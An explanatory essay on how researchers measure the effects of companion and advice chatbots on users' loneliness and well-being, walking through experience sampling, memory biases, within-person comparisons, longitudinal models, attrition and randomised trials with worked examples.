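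Random prompts often miss things that are brief or rare. If Ruth chats for half an hour a day, fewer than two of her 49 prompts will arrive during a chat. Strong feelings are uncommon too. *How Many Times Do People Usually Experience Different Kinds of Stressors* (2025) cites a study that prompted people 12 times a day for five days, in which only 2.9% of the answers showed high stress. Researchers can add event-triggered prompts, such as one each time Ruth closes the chatbot app. They still need the random prompts so they can compare her ratings after chats with her ratings at other times.

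People don't answer every prompt. Adults in the Chicago studies answered about 80% and high school students about 70%, and a large 2023 meta-analysis by Cornelia Wrzus and Andreas Neubauer found an average of 79%. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) cautions that the studies behind such averages vary widely in design, samples, incentives and reporting, and that the averages don't imply that shortening a study always improves compliance. Gudrun Eisele and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students to different questionnaire lengths and numbers of prompts per day, and found that a longer questionnaire lowered compliance but more prompts did not.

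### What memory does to a feeling

Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman found in 2003 that patients remembered a colonoscopy as less unpleasant when doctors prolonged it with a period of milder discomfort. For a randomly chosen half of 682 patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Looking back, these patients rated the procedure's unpleasantness at 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.9 in the other group.

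The difference is small, but adding up the discomfort minute by minute would have produced the opposite result. This fits the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its ending, and give little weight to how long it lasted. If Ruth's chats tend to end warmly, she may remember them as better than they mostly were. One dreadful Thursday could also make her remember the week as worse than it mostly was.

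Over longer periods, people may hardly consult their memories at all. Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore argued in 2002 that people can observe a current emotion and recall episodes from the past few hours or days, but that they describe their feelings over months from beliefs about themselves. As evidence, they found that people answered more slowly as the period grew from the present moment to the past few days, presumably because they had more memories to search, but that answers did not keep slowing for longer periods.

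A 1998 study by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues fits this account. Women described themselves as more emotional than men did on general questionnaires, but the difference disappeared when both rated their emotions right after social interactions over a week. If a survey asks Ruth how she has felt since she got the chatbot, she may likewise report her belief that talking helps.

In a 1997 study by Shiffman, Hufford and colleagues, 127 people who had quit smoking and then slipped recorded their mood on a handheld computer at the time of the slip. About 12 weeks after quitting, they tried to remember that mood. The pattern of moods they remembered correlated with the recorded pattern at only .36 on average. They remembered feeling worse than they had reported at the time, and whether they were smoking again affected their recall. Three months is a long time, so Ruth would probably remember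 last week more accurately.

Recalled feelings are still worth collecting for some purposes. When Derrick Wirtz and colleagues followed students through a spring break, the students' memories of how much they had enjoyed it predicted whether they wanted to repeat it, and their ratings during the holiday did not improve the prediction. A researcher who wants to predict whether Ruth will open the chatbot tomorrow might do better to ask how she remembers today's chat.

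Researchers who sample moments can also stop asking people for causes. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, describes training people to report what they were experiencing when a beep sounded. He did not ask them why they were experiencing it, or even whether it was typical. He also points out that Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people might be accurate if interrupted mid-thought, though he presents the accuracy of such reports as something to test. In a study like this, Ruth reports only her state at each moment, and the researcher has to work out from the ratings whether chatting made a difference.

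### Backdated diaries

All these advantages depend on people answering when they are supposed to. Stone, Shiffman and colleagues tested this in the early 2000s with 80 adults with chronic pain. *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* reports that they asked patients to make three entries a day at set times for 21 days. Half used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry. The others used paper diaries in a binder with a hidden light sensor that recorded when they opened it.

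Patients completed 90% of the paper entries on schedule according to the times they wrote on them, but only 11% according to the sensors. On about a third of the days, patients didn't open the binder, yet they handed in entries for nearly all of those days, so they must have filled those entries in later or in advance. Patients with the electronic diary completed 94% on schedule, but that diary also had an alarm and other features to encourage compliance, so the experiment doesn't show how much the time stamps alone contributed.

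An invented entry does more damage than a blank one, because a researcher can see a blank and allow for it. Phones now record the time of every answer, which makes backdating easy to prevent. Participants can still backdate entries in studies of chatbot users that rely on notes or diaries without time stamps.

### Comparing a user with herself

With many ratings from each person, a researcher can make a *within-person* comparison, such as comparing Ruth's ratings after a chat with her ratings at other times. An ordinary survey makes a *between-person* comparison, which compares people who chat a lot with people who chat a little. The two comparisons can give opposite results, and a researcher who pools all the ratings may not notice.

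Take two invented users who each answer 100 prompts and rate their loneliness from 0 to 10:

| | Prompts that follow a chat | Loneliness after a chat | Loneliness otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| User B | 80 | 6 | 7 |
| Both together | 90 | 5.56 | 3.73 |

Each user is one point less lonely after a chat. But in the pooled data, loneliness is about 1.8 points *higher* after a chat:

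(10 × 2 + 80 × 6) / 90 − (90 × 3 + 20 × 7) / 110 = 5.56 − 3.73 = 1.83

This happens because User B, who is always lonelier, contributed 80 of the 90 ratings that followed a chat, while User A contributed 90 of the other 110. The pooled figure therefore mostly reflects the difference between the two users. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The usual remedy is to subtract each person's average from each of her ratings. User A averages 2.9, so her ratings become −0.9 after a chat and 0.1 otherwise. User B averages 6.2, so hers become −0.2 and 0.8. Both users' ratings are one point lower after a chat. The researcher can analyse the two averages separately, since they contain the between-person information.

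Subtracting the averages removes everything about the users that stays constant during the study, such as their personality, their income and whether they live alone. It also removes constant answering habits, such as always understating loneliness by a point.

But it also removes the chatbot's slow effects. Suppose that two years ago User B had friends and would have rated her loneliness 2 after a chat and 3 otherwise, and that she has since lost those friends because she chats every evening. The chatbot would have made her four points lonelier, but a week of prompts would still show only that she feels a point less lonely after each chat.

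### Why the one point may not be an effect

User B chooses when to chat. If she opens the chatbot when she is loneliest, comparing her ratings after chats with those at other times could understate how much it helps. But her loneliness might also have eased without it, as Ruth's low mood might have lifted on its own. A rating just before each chat, which researchers collected in a month-long British trial, would show how lonely she was then, but not how lonely she would have been later without the chat. She may also chat mainly after dinner, when she is less lonely anyway. Tossing a coin each evening to decide whether she chats would settle this, as it would for Ruth.

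Missed prompts cause a different problem, because people don't miss them at random. Lorraine, the pseudonym of a high school student in the Chicago research, learned midway through her week that she could not spend her first year of college in Spain. From then on she reported feeling lonely whenever she was alone. On Sunday, feeling ill after a night out, she turned off her pager for part of the day, so the record is missing one of her worst stretches.

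A respectable compliance rate can hide such gaps. Suppose 40 of Ruth's prompts come at ordinary moments, when she would rate her loneliness 3, and 10 come at bad ones, when she would rate it 8. Her true average is 4. If she answers 36 of the ordinary prompts and only 4 of the bad ones, her compliance is 80%, about the norm, but her measured average is 3.5. She might also ignore her phone when a conversation with the chatbot absorbs her, which would leave mostly her duller chats in the sample.

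Asking people about a feeling seven times a day might change it, a problem researchers call *reactivity*. In the Chicago studies, average moods were reassuringly similar in the first and second halves of the week. But participants felt slightly more constrained in the second half, and adults' ratings varied less, perhaps because their moods had evened out or because they had begun to answer mechanically. About a third of the American adults said the pager had become disruptive or annoying by the end. Prompts about loneliness could be worse for someone living alone, since each one could remind her that nobody is there.

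Every answer is still a self-report. At 3 p.m., Ruth can say she feels better than she does as easily as she can at the end of the month. If the phone asks whether she has just used a chatbot and then how she feels, she can guess what the researcher wants to know, so it is better to ask about mood first. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2023) lists the reliability of momentary ratings among the open problems, along with when the method should be the standard for judging other measures.

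### Studies of chatbot users

Few published studies from 2025 and 2026 prompt chatbot users at random moments and compare their mood after chats with their mood at other times. Several others use a partly similar design.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports four studies of apps that offer an artificial conversation partner. One followed people for a week and found that they were consistently less lonely after using a companion. The abstract accurately calls these "momentary reductions", since people could feel better after each session and still be as lonely at the end of the week as at the start. Another study found that people underestimated how much a companion would relieve their loneliness, which suggests that users' beliefs about chatbots can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

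In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), 334 people talked to a chatbot and 193 wrote journal entries on the same set of topics, then rated how happy they felt at that moment. Those who had chatted reported feeling happier, particularly after topics such as depression or guilt. Asking people in the moment largely avoids recall errors, but the researchers chose the topics and when people chatted. Ruth makes those choices herself, and when she doesn't chat, she seldom writes in a journal instead.

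Few diary studies of chatbot users sample moments. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* followed people for four weeks as they used the mental health chatbots Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each. Participants took screenshots and made notes at emotionally significant moments, and completed a well-being questionnaire every two weeks. Such notes can show what a good or bad exchange is like, but using them to measure average mood would bring back the bias towards peaks, because participants skip the dull exchanges.

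The diary part of *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* consists of one entry each from 15 members of the meditation app Headspace, 11 of whom had tried its AI companion. Two-thirds had a positive first impression. Because there is only one entry per person, we can't compare the same person's reports at different times.

Researchers have done more of this work on employees and students, usually to answer other questions. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work*, examined day by day how AI tools help and hinder learning on the job. Kleine, Schaffernak and Lermer (2025), in *Exploring predictors of AI chatbot usage intensity among students*, separated within-person from between-person relationships to explain how much students use chatbots rather than how chatbots affect them.

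*No person is an island*, a 2023 paper, examines loneliness among employees who work with AI systems, not necessarily chatbots. Prothom Alo's *Loneliness, insomnia linked to work with AI systems* describes a three-week survey of 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company. Engineers who interacted with AI more often were more likely to report loneliness, but this compares different people, so the link could reflect the kind of job they had. The researchers also told half of 126 property consultants in Indonesia to use AI as much as possible for three days and the other half to avoid it, and found similar results.

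For some outcomes in the Taiwanese survey, the researchers asked people who knew the engineers instead of the engineers themselves. Coworkers rated how helpful each engineer was, and family members reported on insomnia and on drinking after work. Relatives may well know when an engineer was awake at night, though they can't feel the engineer's loneliness.

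## What can following the same users over time show?

A week of prompts might show that Ruth feels better after each chat, but not whether a year of chatting has left her lonelier. To find that out, researchers need a *longitudinal study*, in which they measure the same people two or more times, often months apart.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied well-being using the 2025 survey of Character.AI users, in which everyone was questioned only once. Few users named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Many described benefits, and some used phrases such as "emotional support" for their relationship with a chatbot. Yet people who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than people who used chatbots equally intensively for other reasons (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to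 −0.25). Among the 237 users who donated their chat histories, those with more companionship conversations also reported lower well-being, so the link doesn't depend on how people describe their own use.

The users may still be right that the chatbot comforts them. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, people with low well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. The survey measured everyone's well-being only once, so it can't show whether it was getting worse, even though the announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, is titled *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

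Questioning the same people again would give researchers a baseline, so they could compare users who started out equally lonely. It would also show the order of events, since loneliness in December can't have caused chatbot use the previous January. But it would still not show how those users would have felt without the chatbot.

### Which came first?

Researchers often analyse repeated surveys with a *cross-lagged model*, which predicts each person's loneliness from her answers to the previous survey:

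loneliness now = a × loneliness before + b × chatbot use before

Here *a* measures how much loneliness persists. The number of interest, *b*, measures how much lonelier heavier users are now than lighter users who were equally lonely before. If *b* is 0.1 in standard deviation units, and two people were equally lonely in January but one used the chatbot one standard deviation more, that person will be 0.1 standard deviations lonelier in May, on average.

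The mirror image predicts chatbot use:

chatbot use now = c × chatbot use before + d × loneliness before

If d is positive, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more. Both b and d can be positive, in which case loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

Chatbot use can come before a psychological change without causing it. A woman who learns in January that her partner will move out in March may start talking to a chatbot straight away and be lonelier in May. The break-up explains both her chatbot use and her later loneliness.

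A single b can also hide opposing effects. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that a chatbot's support could comfort lonely students but also make them more uneasy with real people. If these effects were equally strong, b would be zero.

### People who are always lonelier

Suppose Ana's loneliness is usually around 7 and Ben's around 3. Ana talks to a chatbot every day, Ben never does, and the chatbot has no effect on Ana. In January Ana has a good week and Ben has a bad one, so both score 5. By May they are back to 7 and 3.

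In the cross-lagged model, Ana and Ben start out equally lonely, and the chatbot user ends up four points lonelier. With enough pairs like this, b comes out positive even though the chatbot did nothing. This happens because a single January score is a poor measure of how lonely someone usually is, and chatbot use provides more information about that.

The *random-intercept* version of the model deals with this by estimating each person's usual level from all her surveys and analysing only her departures from it:

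loneliness now − usual loneliness = a × (loneliness before − usual loneliness) + b × (chatbot use before − usual chatbot use)

In January Ana was two points less lonely than usual, but her chatbot use was no different from usual, so the model gives no grounds for attributing what happened next to the chatbot. Now b measures whether people who use a chatbot more than usual become lonelier than usual. This is the same within-person comparison as in experience sampling, but over months.

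The method generally needs at least three surveys, because two are too few to tell a person's usual level from a mood that has lasted. Like any within-person comparison, it misses harm that a chatbot did before the study began. It also doesn't remove confounders that change during the study, such as a break-up.

### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Folk and Dunn surveyed them four times, four months apart, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Each time, participants said how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, for example for regular conversations or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In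 each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use.

People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

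Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a sense of social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a chatbot habit is unlikely to reshape. That is plausible, although scores on the connection measure can change, since people who went through a break-up felt less connected four months later. Chance is another possible explanation. The isolation measure was a single question, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Also, a significant result on one measure and a non-significant one on another don't show that the two results differ.

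Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups, moves and other major life events, which helps account for some confounders. Those questions wouldn't catch slower changes, such as a fading friendship. The answers also covered four months at a time, and people describing their feelings over that long a period may rely partly on beliefs about themselves.

The gap between surveys affects what a study can find. If a month of heavy chatbot use made someone one point lonelier, and half of the extra loneliness faded every month, only 0.06 points would be left after four months and almost none after a year. But if chatbots harm users by slowly replacing friends, four months may be too short for the harm to appear. Estimates of b from studies with different gaps are therefore not comparable. Dunn, who worries more about long-term effects than immediate ones, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine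 if there is nothing else to eat but a poor replacement for meals.

### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how far they used them for companionship, and how much they told the chatbots about themselves, and recorded zero use for the 108 returning participants who had stopped.

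Heavier users in the first survey tended to still be heavier users in the second, a year later. Heavier users in the second survey also reported lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their use and well-being in the first. The researchers concluded that sustained use predicts lower well-being, mainly because heavy users spend less time with other people.

The year between the surveys contributes less to this result than it seems to. How intensively people used chatbots in the first survey did not directly predict their well-being in the second (−0.03, p = 0.51). The negative link is between use and well-being in the second survey, which people reported in the same sitting. Users whose lives got worse during the year might have turned to the chatbot for that reason, and the model did not include a path from earlier well-being to later use, which could have captured part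 of this effect. Two surveys are also too few to separate people's usual levels of use and well-being from changes in them.

The evidence about human contact is weaker still, because only the second survey asked about it. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). The part of the link that runs through human contact is the product of the two:

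−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The part of the link that human contact doesn't explain is −0.06. Human contact accounts for less than a third of the link, although the abstract says that it "mainly" explains it. The −0.06 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't make it zero. Users who had few friends all along would produce the same numbers as users whose chatbots had replaced their friends.

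In the 2025 survey, by contrast, more intensive users reported *higher* well-being once the researchers took companionship into account. The two analyses adjust for different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Perhaps cheerful people are keener on most things, including chatbots, which would make heavy use look beneficial in a one-off survey. Acquiescence could have the same effect, since people expressed both their enthusiasm for chatbots and their satisfaction with life by agreeing with statements.

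The question about companionship also changed between the surveys. In the first survey, participants had to choose one main purpose from companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity. A year later, they rated how much they used chatbots for each. Someone who chose entertainment in the first survey and rated companionship highly in the second may have been using chatbots the same way both times.

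The researchers did ask people both times to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number whose descriptions suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out everyone who had quit.

### Who comes back?

Losing participants between surveys, which researchers call *attrition*, can create a change that never happened. Suppose 100 users all score 5 for loneliness in January. By December, 50 have dropped to 4 and 50 have risen to 6, so the average is still 5. If 40 of the less lonely users answer the second survey but only 20 of the lonelier ones do, the average among those who return is

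(40 × 4 + 20 × 6) / 60 = 4.67

and the chatbot appears to have helped.

The Character.AI follow-up lost 62.9% of its participants, mainly because many had left Prolific, the platform that recruited them. Other things being equal, people with higher well-being and more intensive users were less likely to return. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but if the first average includes the people who later dropped out, some of that decline reflects who came back.

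Zhang and colleagues estimated how likely each person was to return for a later survey and used these estimates to correct their results. This correction works best when the first survey recorded the factors that lead people to drop out. It can do little about a user who made friends after the first survey, deleted the app and lost interest in surveys, because her first answers would not have distinguished her from users who stayed.

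### When a 6 stops meaning 6

Even someone who answers every survey may change how she uses the scale, which psychologists call *response shift*. In January, Ruth might rate an evening without company a 4 for loneliness. After a year with a chatbot that always replies at once, she may expect the same of her friends and rate an identical evening a 6. It would be hard to tell how much of the two-point rise was greater loneliness and how much was a new standard.

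Ruth's standard could also shift the other way. If she gets used to seeing few people, she may stop counting a quiet weekend as lonely, and her scores could improve while her social life shrinks. Subtracting January's score from December's removes the effect of a constant habit of rounding down, but not the effect of a shifting standard.

Researchers can check whether participants' standards have changed by asking them in every survey to rate the same short description of an invented person's week. If Ruth rates that person as lonelier in December than in January, her standard for loneliness has probably changed. Researchers can also ask about things that are easier to count, such as how many evenings she spent with other people.

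### What people wrote before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit posts instead of using rating scales. They identified users of Replika, a companion app, by phrases such as "my Replika", and collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They then used software to estimate what share of the posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

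This is a *quasi-experiment*, which compares groups as an experiment would but without random assignment. The researchers matched 1,984 Replika users with people who had posted similar things equally often. Some of these people posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, some in forums about voice assistants, and some in forums unrelated to AI. The researchers then calculated a *difference in differences*:

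effect = (Replika users after − before) − (matched users after − before)

If lonely posts rose from 1.0% to 1.8% among Replika users and from 1.0% to 1.3% among matched users, the estimate would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 percentage points. The change among matched users stands in for the counterfactual, on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The actual estimates, in percentage points, were:

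| Posts expressing | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice assistant forums | Compared with forums unrelated to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

All nine increases were statistically significant. They are also small, since half a percentage point is one post in 200.

This study didn't rely on users' memories or on answers that could be shaped by what they thought the researchers wanted. But it treats a person's first post about Replika as the start of their use, and they may have been using the app for months by then. A particular event may also have prompted the post. In early 2023, near the start of the study period, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, which distressed many users. Anyone who first posted because of this would count as having become more distressed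 after starting to use Replika, even though they were upset about the removal.

People also write about loneliness more when they join a forum where others discuss it. A post saying "I was so lonely before I met my Rep" might be counted as expressing loneliness. Someone who downloads Replika after a bereavement would probably have written sadder posts that year anyway. Yuan and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such life events.

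They also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. Many said the apps gave them comfort, a place to talk without being judged, and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations. Some had withdrawn from other people. One user no longer saw the need for a circle of friends because "Replika is enough for me", and said that when they tried to put human connection first, they ended up in bed chatting with Replika.

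The interviews and the Reddit posts agree on two points. Replika users wrote more about loneliness, and some interviewees described becoming more isolated. Replika users also wrote more about other people and relationships, which fits the interviewees' accounts of opening up and feeling heard. The two sources agree less on mood. Interviewees often said their companions made them feel better, while the language in the Reddit posts became more depressed. Both could be true if the companions' comfort is brief.

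The agreement between the interviews and the Reddit results only modestly supports a causal claim. The researchers recruited the interviewees separately, so they did not compare any interviewee's account with that person's own posts. They also used the interviews to explain the Reddit results, and 18 long interviews about a companion will usually contain something that fits those results.

### A month without a control group

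In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people who already had AI companions to talk once a week for four weeks to Study Bot, a chatbot with no invented personality. After each conversation, participants rated Study Bot on the same questions they had earlier answered about their own companions. The table shows how much lower they rated Study Bot on three of the 22 measures.

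| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Ability to think and act | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The gaps between participants' ratings of Study Bot and of their own companions shrank after the second week, and Hwang and colleagues concluded that people can develop a relationship like the one with their own companion in as few as four conversations. But the gaps were about the same in week 4 as in week 1. Participants seem to have rated Study Bot much like their own companions in week 1, rated it lower in week 2, and then returned to roughly their first ratings.

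Without a control group, it is hard to say why the ratings recovered. Participants may have grown fond of Study Bot. The low ratings in week 2 may have reflected disappointment that would have worn off anyway, or people may have returned to their habitual answers after seeing the same questions so many times. The number of participants also fell from 110 to 84, and less engaged participants were more likely to leave, which the researchers say may have exaggerated the effects. All the participants had other AI companions, which they could keep using throughout the month.

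Hwang and colleagues could have randomly assigned some participants to wait and talk to Study Bot only in the fourth week. If these people had felt as attached to it after one conversation as the others did after four, the earlier conversations would not have increased attachment.

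## What do randomised trials add for mood and well-being?

Ruth can't say what her evenings would have been like without the chatbot. A *randomised trial* can show only how similar people fared, on average, when they were randomly assigned to do something else. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial by researchers mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They recruited 2,302 people who broadly represented the British population, and each talked to the AI model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned about eight in nine of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss a hobby. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to answer more questions.

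| | Discussed a personal problem | Discussed a hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated the advice than non-followers did (5-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Crossed into the range that suggests depression or anxiety | about 6–8% | about 6–8% |

The 75.6% needs to be compared with the right-hand column, where most people in the hobby group also said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. GPT-4o makes suggestions even when someone only wants to talk about a pastime. A good part of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how easy such suggestions are to follow, or how readily people say they followed them, rather than unusual persuasiveness.

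The remaining gap of 16 percentage points doesn't measure how much the chatbot changed people's behaviour either. Advice to see a doctor differs from advice to try a new board game, and some people would have seen the doctor anyway. To measure the change, researchers could ask both groups, without mentioning advice, whether they had done particular things, such as booking an appointment.

The ratings in the second row came from the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Followers' ratings were one point higher than non-followers', but the gap was the same among people who had talked about hobbies, so it is weak evidence that the advice worked. Followers' well-being also improved by 0.11 more than non-followers' on the researchers' combined scale, but in the hobby group the difference was 0.17. The study randomised what people talked about but not who acted on the advice,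 and a person who is ready to change her life may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Luettgau and colleagues add that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it.

The hobby group had a similar rate in the last row, which suggests that these changes were mostly the ordinary ups and downs of a few weeks. Without that comparison, the row would be alarming, since it could suggest that about one conversation in fifteen causes depression or anxiety.

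Well-being was slightly lower (by 0.09) straight after a conversation about a problem than after one about a hobby. By the follow-up, people who had talked through a problem with GPT-4o were about as well off as those who had chatted to it about a hobby (difference −0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). The paper's full title says that the advice "does not improve their well-being", which goes a little further than the comparison allows, because everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o. If both kinds of conversation had helped equally, the difference would still have been close to zero.

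The trial also randomised whether GPT-4o received personal details about the people it was advising. When it had the details, 77.7% of people said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. These differences are small, but they are better evidence of an effect than the larger gap between people who said they followed the advice and those who said they didn't, because people were assigned to receive personalised advice at random.

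### Comparing chatbots with chatbots

Researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks under one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The last two are harder to measure than loneliness.

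The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between the groups. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* quotes the paper's statement that some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". The revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but it reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had.

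The finding about heavy use comes from a randomised trial, but the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked. The comparison between heavy and light users is therefore as open to confounding as it would be in a survey that followed people for a month. To test the effect of the amount of use, the researchers would have had to assign it, for example by asking some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

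The randomised comparison found no significant difference between the nine versions, but it doesn't show whether using any of them changed how lonely people were. If all nine had made people lonelier, or less lonely, by the same amount, the trial would still have found no difference between them.

The trial could also have missed small differences. About 327 people used each way of communicating, so a comparison between two of these groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting scores.

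*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), has a similar limit. Its 992 participants sought relationship advice from an AI model every day for five days. One version of the model remembered their earlier conversations, another had a summary of their answers to a survey, and a third had neither. Participants' views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly over the five days and differed much less between versions. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure. That may be right, but all participants both used the AI repeatedly and answered the same questions five times, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

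### A stranger, a journal and a word game

A trial can show what a chatbot adds to someone's life only if it includes a group that does something else. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia gave each of 296 first-semester students one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen, show empathy and behave like a supportive friend.

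According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted each other and by about 2% in each of the other groups. The equal fall in the journal and chatbot groups suggests that writing a sentence a day helps as much as talking to Sam, or that loneliness eases slightly in the first weeks of university whatever people do. Without the journal group, the 2% could be read as a small benefit of the chatbot. The result among students with human partners shows that a larger fall was possible.

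UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students who chatted with the chatbot Sam were in less of a bad mood afterwards than students who journalled. A student who said "I feel better when I talk to Sam" would have been describing her evenings fairly. A survey might have counted her as less lonely because of the chatbot, but her loneliness score two weeks later would not have supported that.

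Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The researchers suspect that people also need to give support, since students showed far less empathy to Sam than to each other. The trial did not vary how much support students could give, so this is a guess, and there are more ordinary explanations. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group. By the end, a third of the students with human partners had exchanged contact details.

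The trial therefore compared Sam with starting to get to know another person, which is more than the word "texting" suggests. The comparison is still useful to a university deciding whether to pay for a chatbot or pair up its new students. It is less informative about a housebound 80-year-old, whose alternative to a chatbot may be watching television.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) used a less sociable alternative, word games such as Wordle. They assigned 183 people to either play these games or chat with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots, and the 155 who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

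The researchers measured social effects in two ways. They asked participants for causal reports of how helpful or harmful the daily task had been for their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. Participants also completed questionnaires about loneliness and *social health*, whose items, such as "I feel I belong in my community", mention neither Replika nor word games.

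The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure, so participants did not clearly give Replika more credit for their social lives than they gave Wordle. But with about 78 people in each group, the margin of error is around 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed an effect that mattered.

Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said that it had done more good for their relationships, with a correlation of .61 after one week and .71 after three weeks. But how humanlike they found it had no significant relationship with their social health.

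Guingrich and Graziano could have missed a weak link with social health, because in a group of 78 a correlation has to reach about .22 to be statistically significant. They also compared people's social health scores rather than changes in those scores, so someone who had improved from a low starting point would not have stood out. And they did not assign people to see Replika as humanlike, so those who saw it that way may simply have liked it more and rated it highly on every question.

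One difference between the groups was statistically significant. After one and two weeks, Replika users expressed more desire for company or support than the word-game players, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The difference was no longer detectable by the third week. Talking to Replika may have made people want company, or reminded them that they already did. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared the groups on several measures at several times.

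### How waiting lists change the answer

Trials of therapy chatbots often report much larger benefits. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. In the trial, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either used Therabot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. According to New Atlas, the users with depression reported an average fall of 51% in their symptoms, and those with anxiety reported a fall of 31%.

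These percentages are before-and-after changes among the people who used Therabot, so they include any improvement that would have happened without it. If depression among people on the waiting list had fallen by 20%, for example, Therabot would account for 31 of the 51 percentage points.

Even after that subtraction, the remainder would include more than the effect of the chatbot's conversation. Therabot prompted its users every day, and people may improve because they have a routine, feel looked after or expect to get better. People on the waiting list knew that treatment was coming, so some may have put off looking for other help. Comparing a chatbot with a journal or a word game is a harder test than comparing it with a waiting list, because those tasks also give people a routine.

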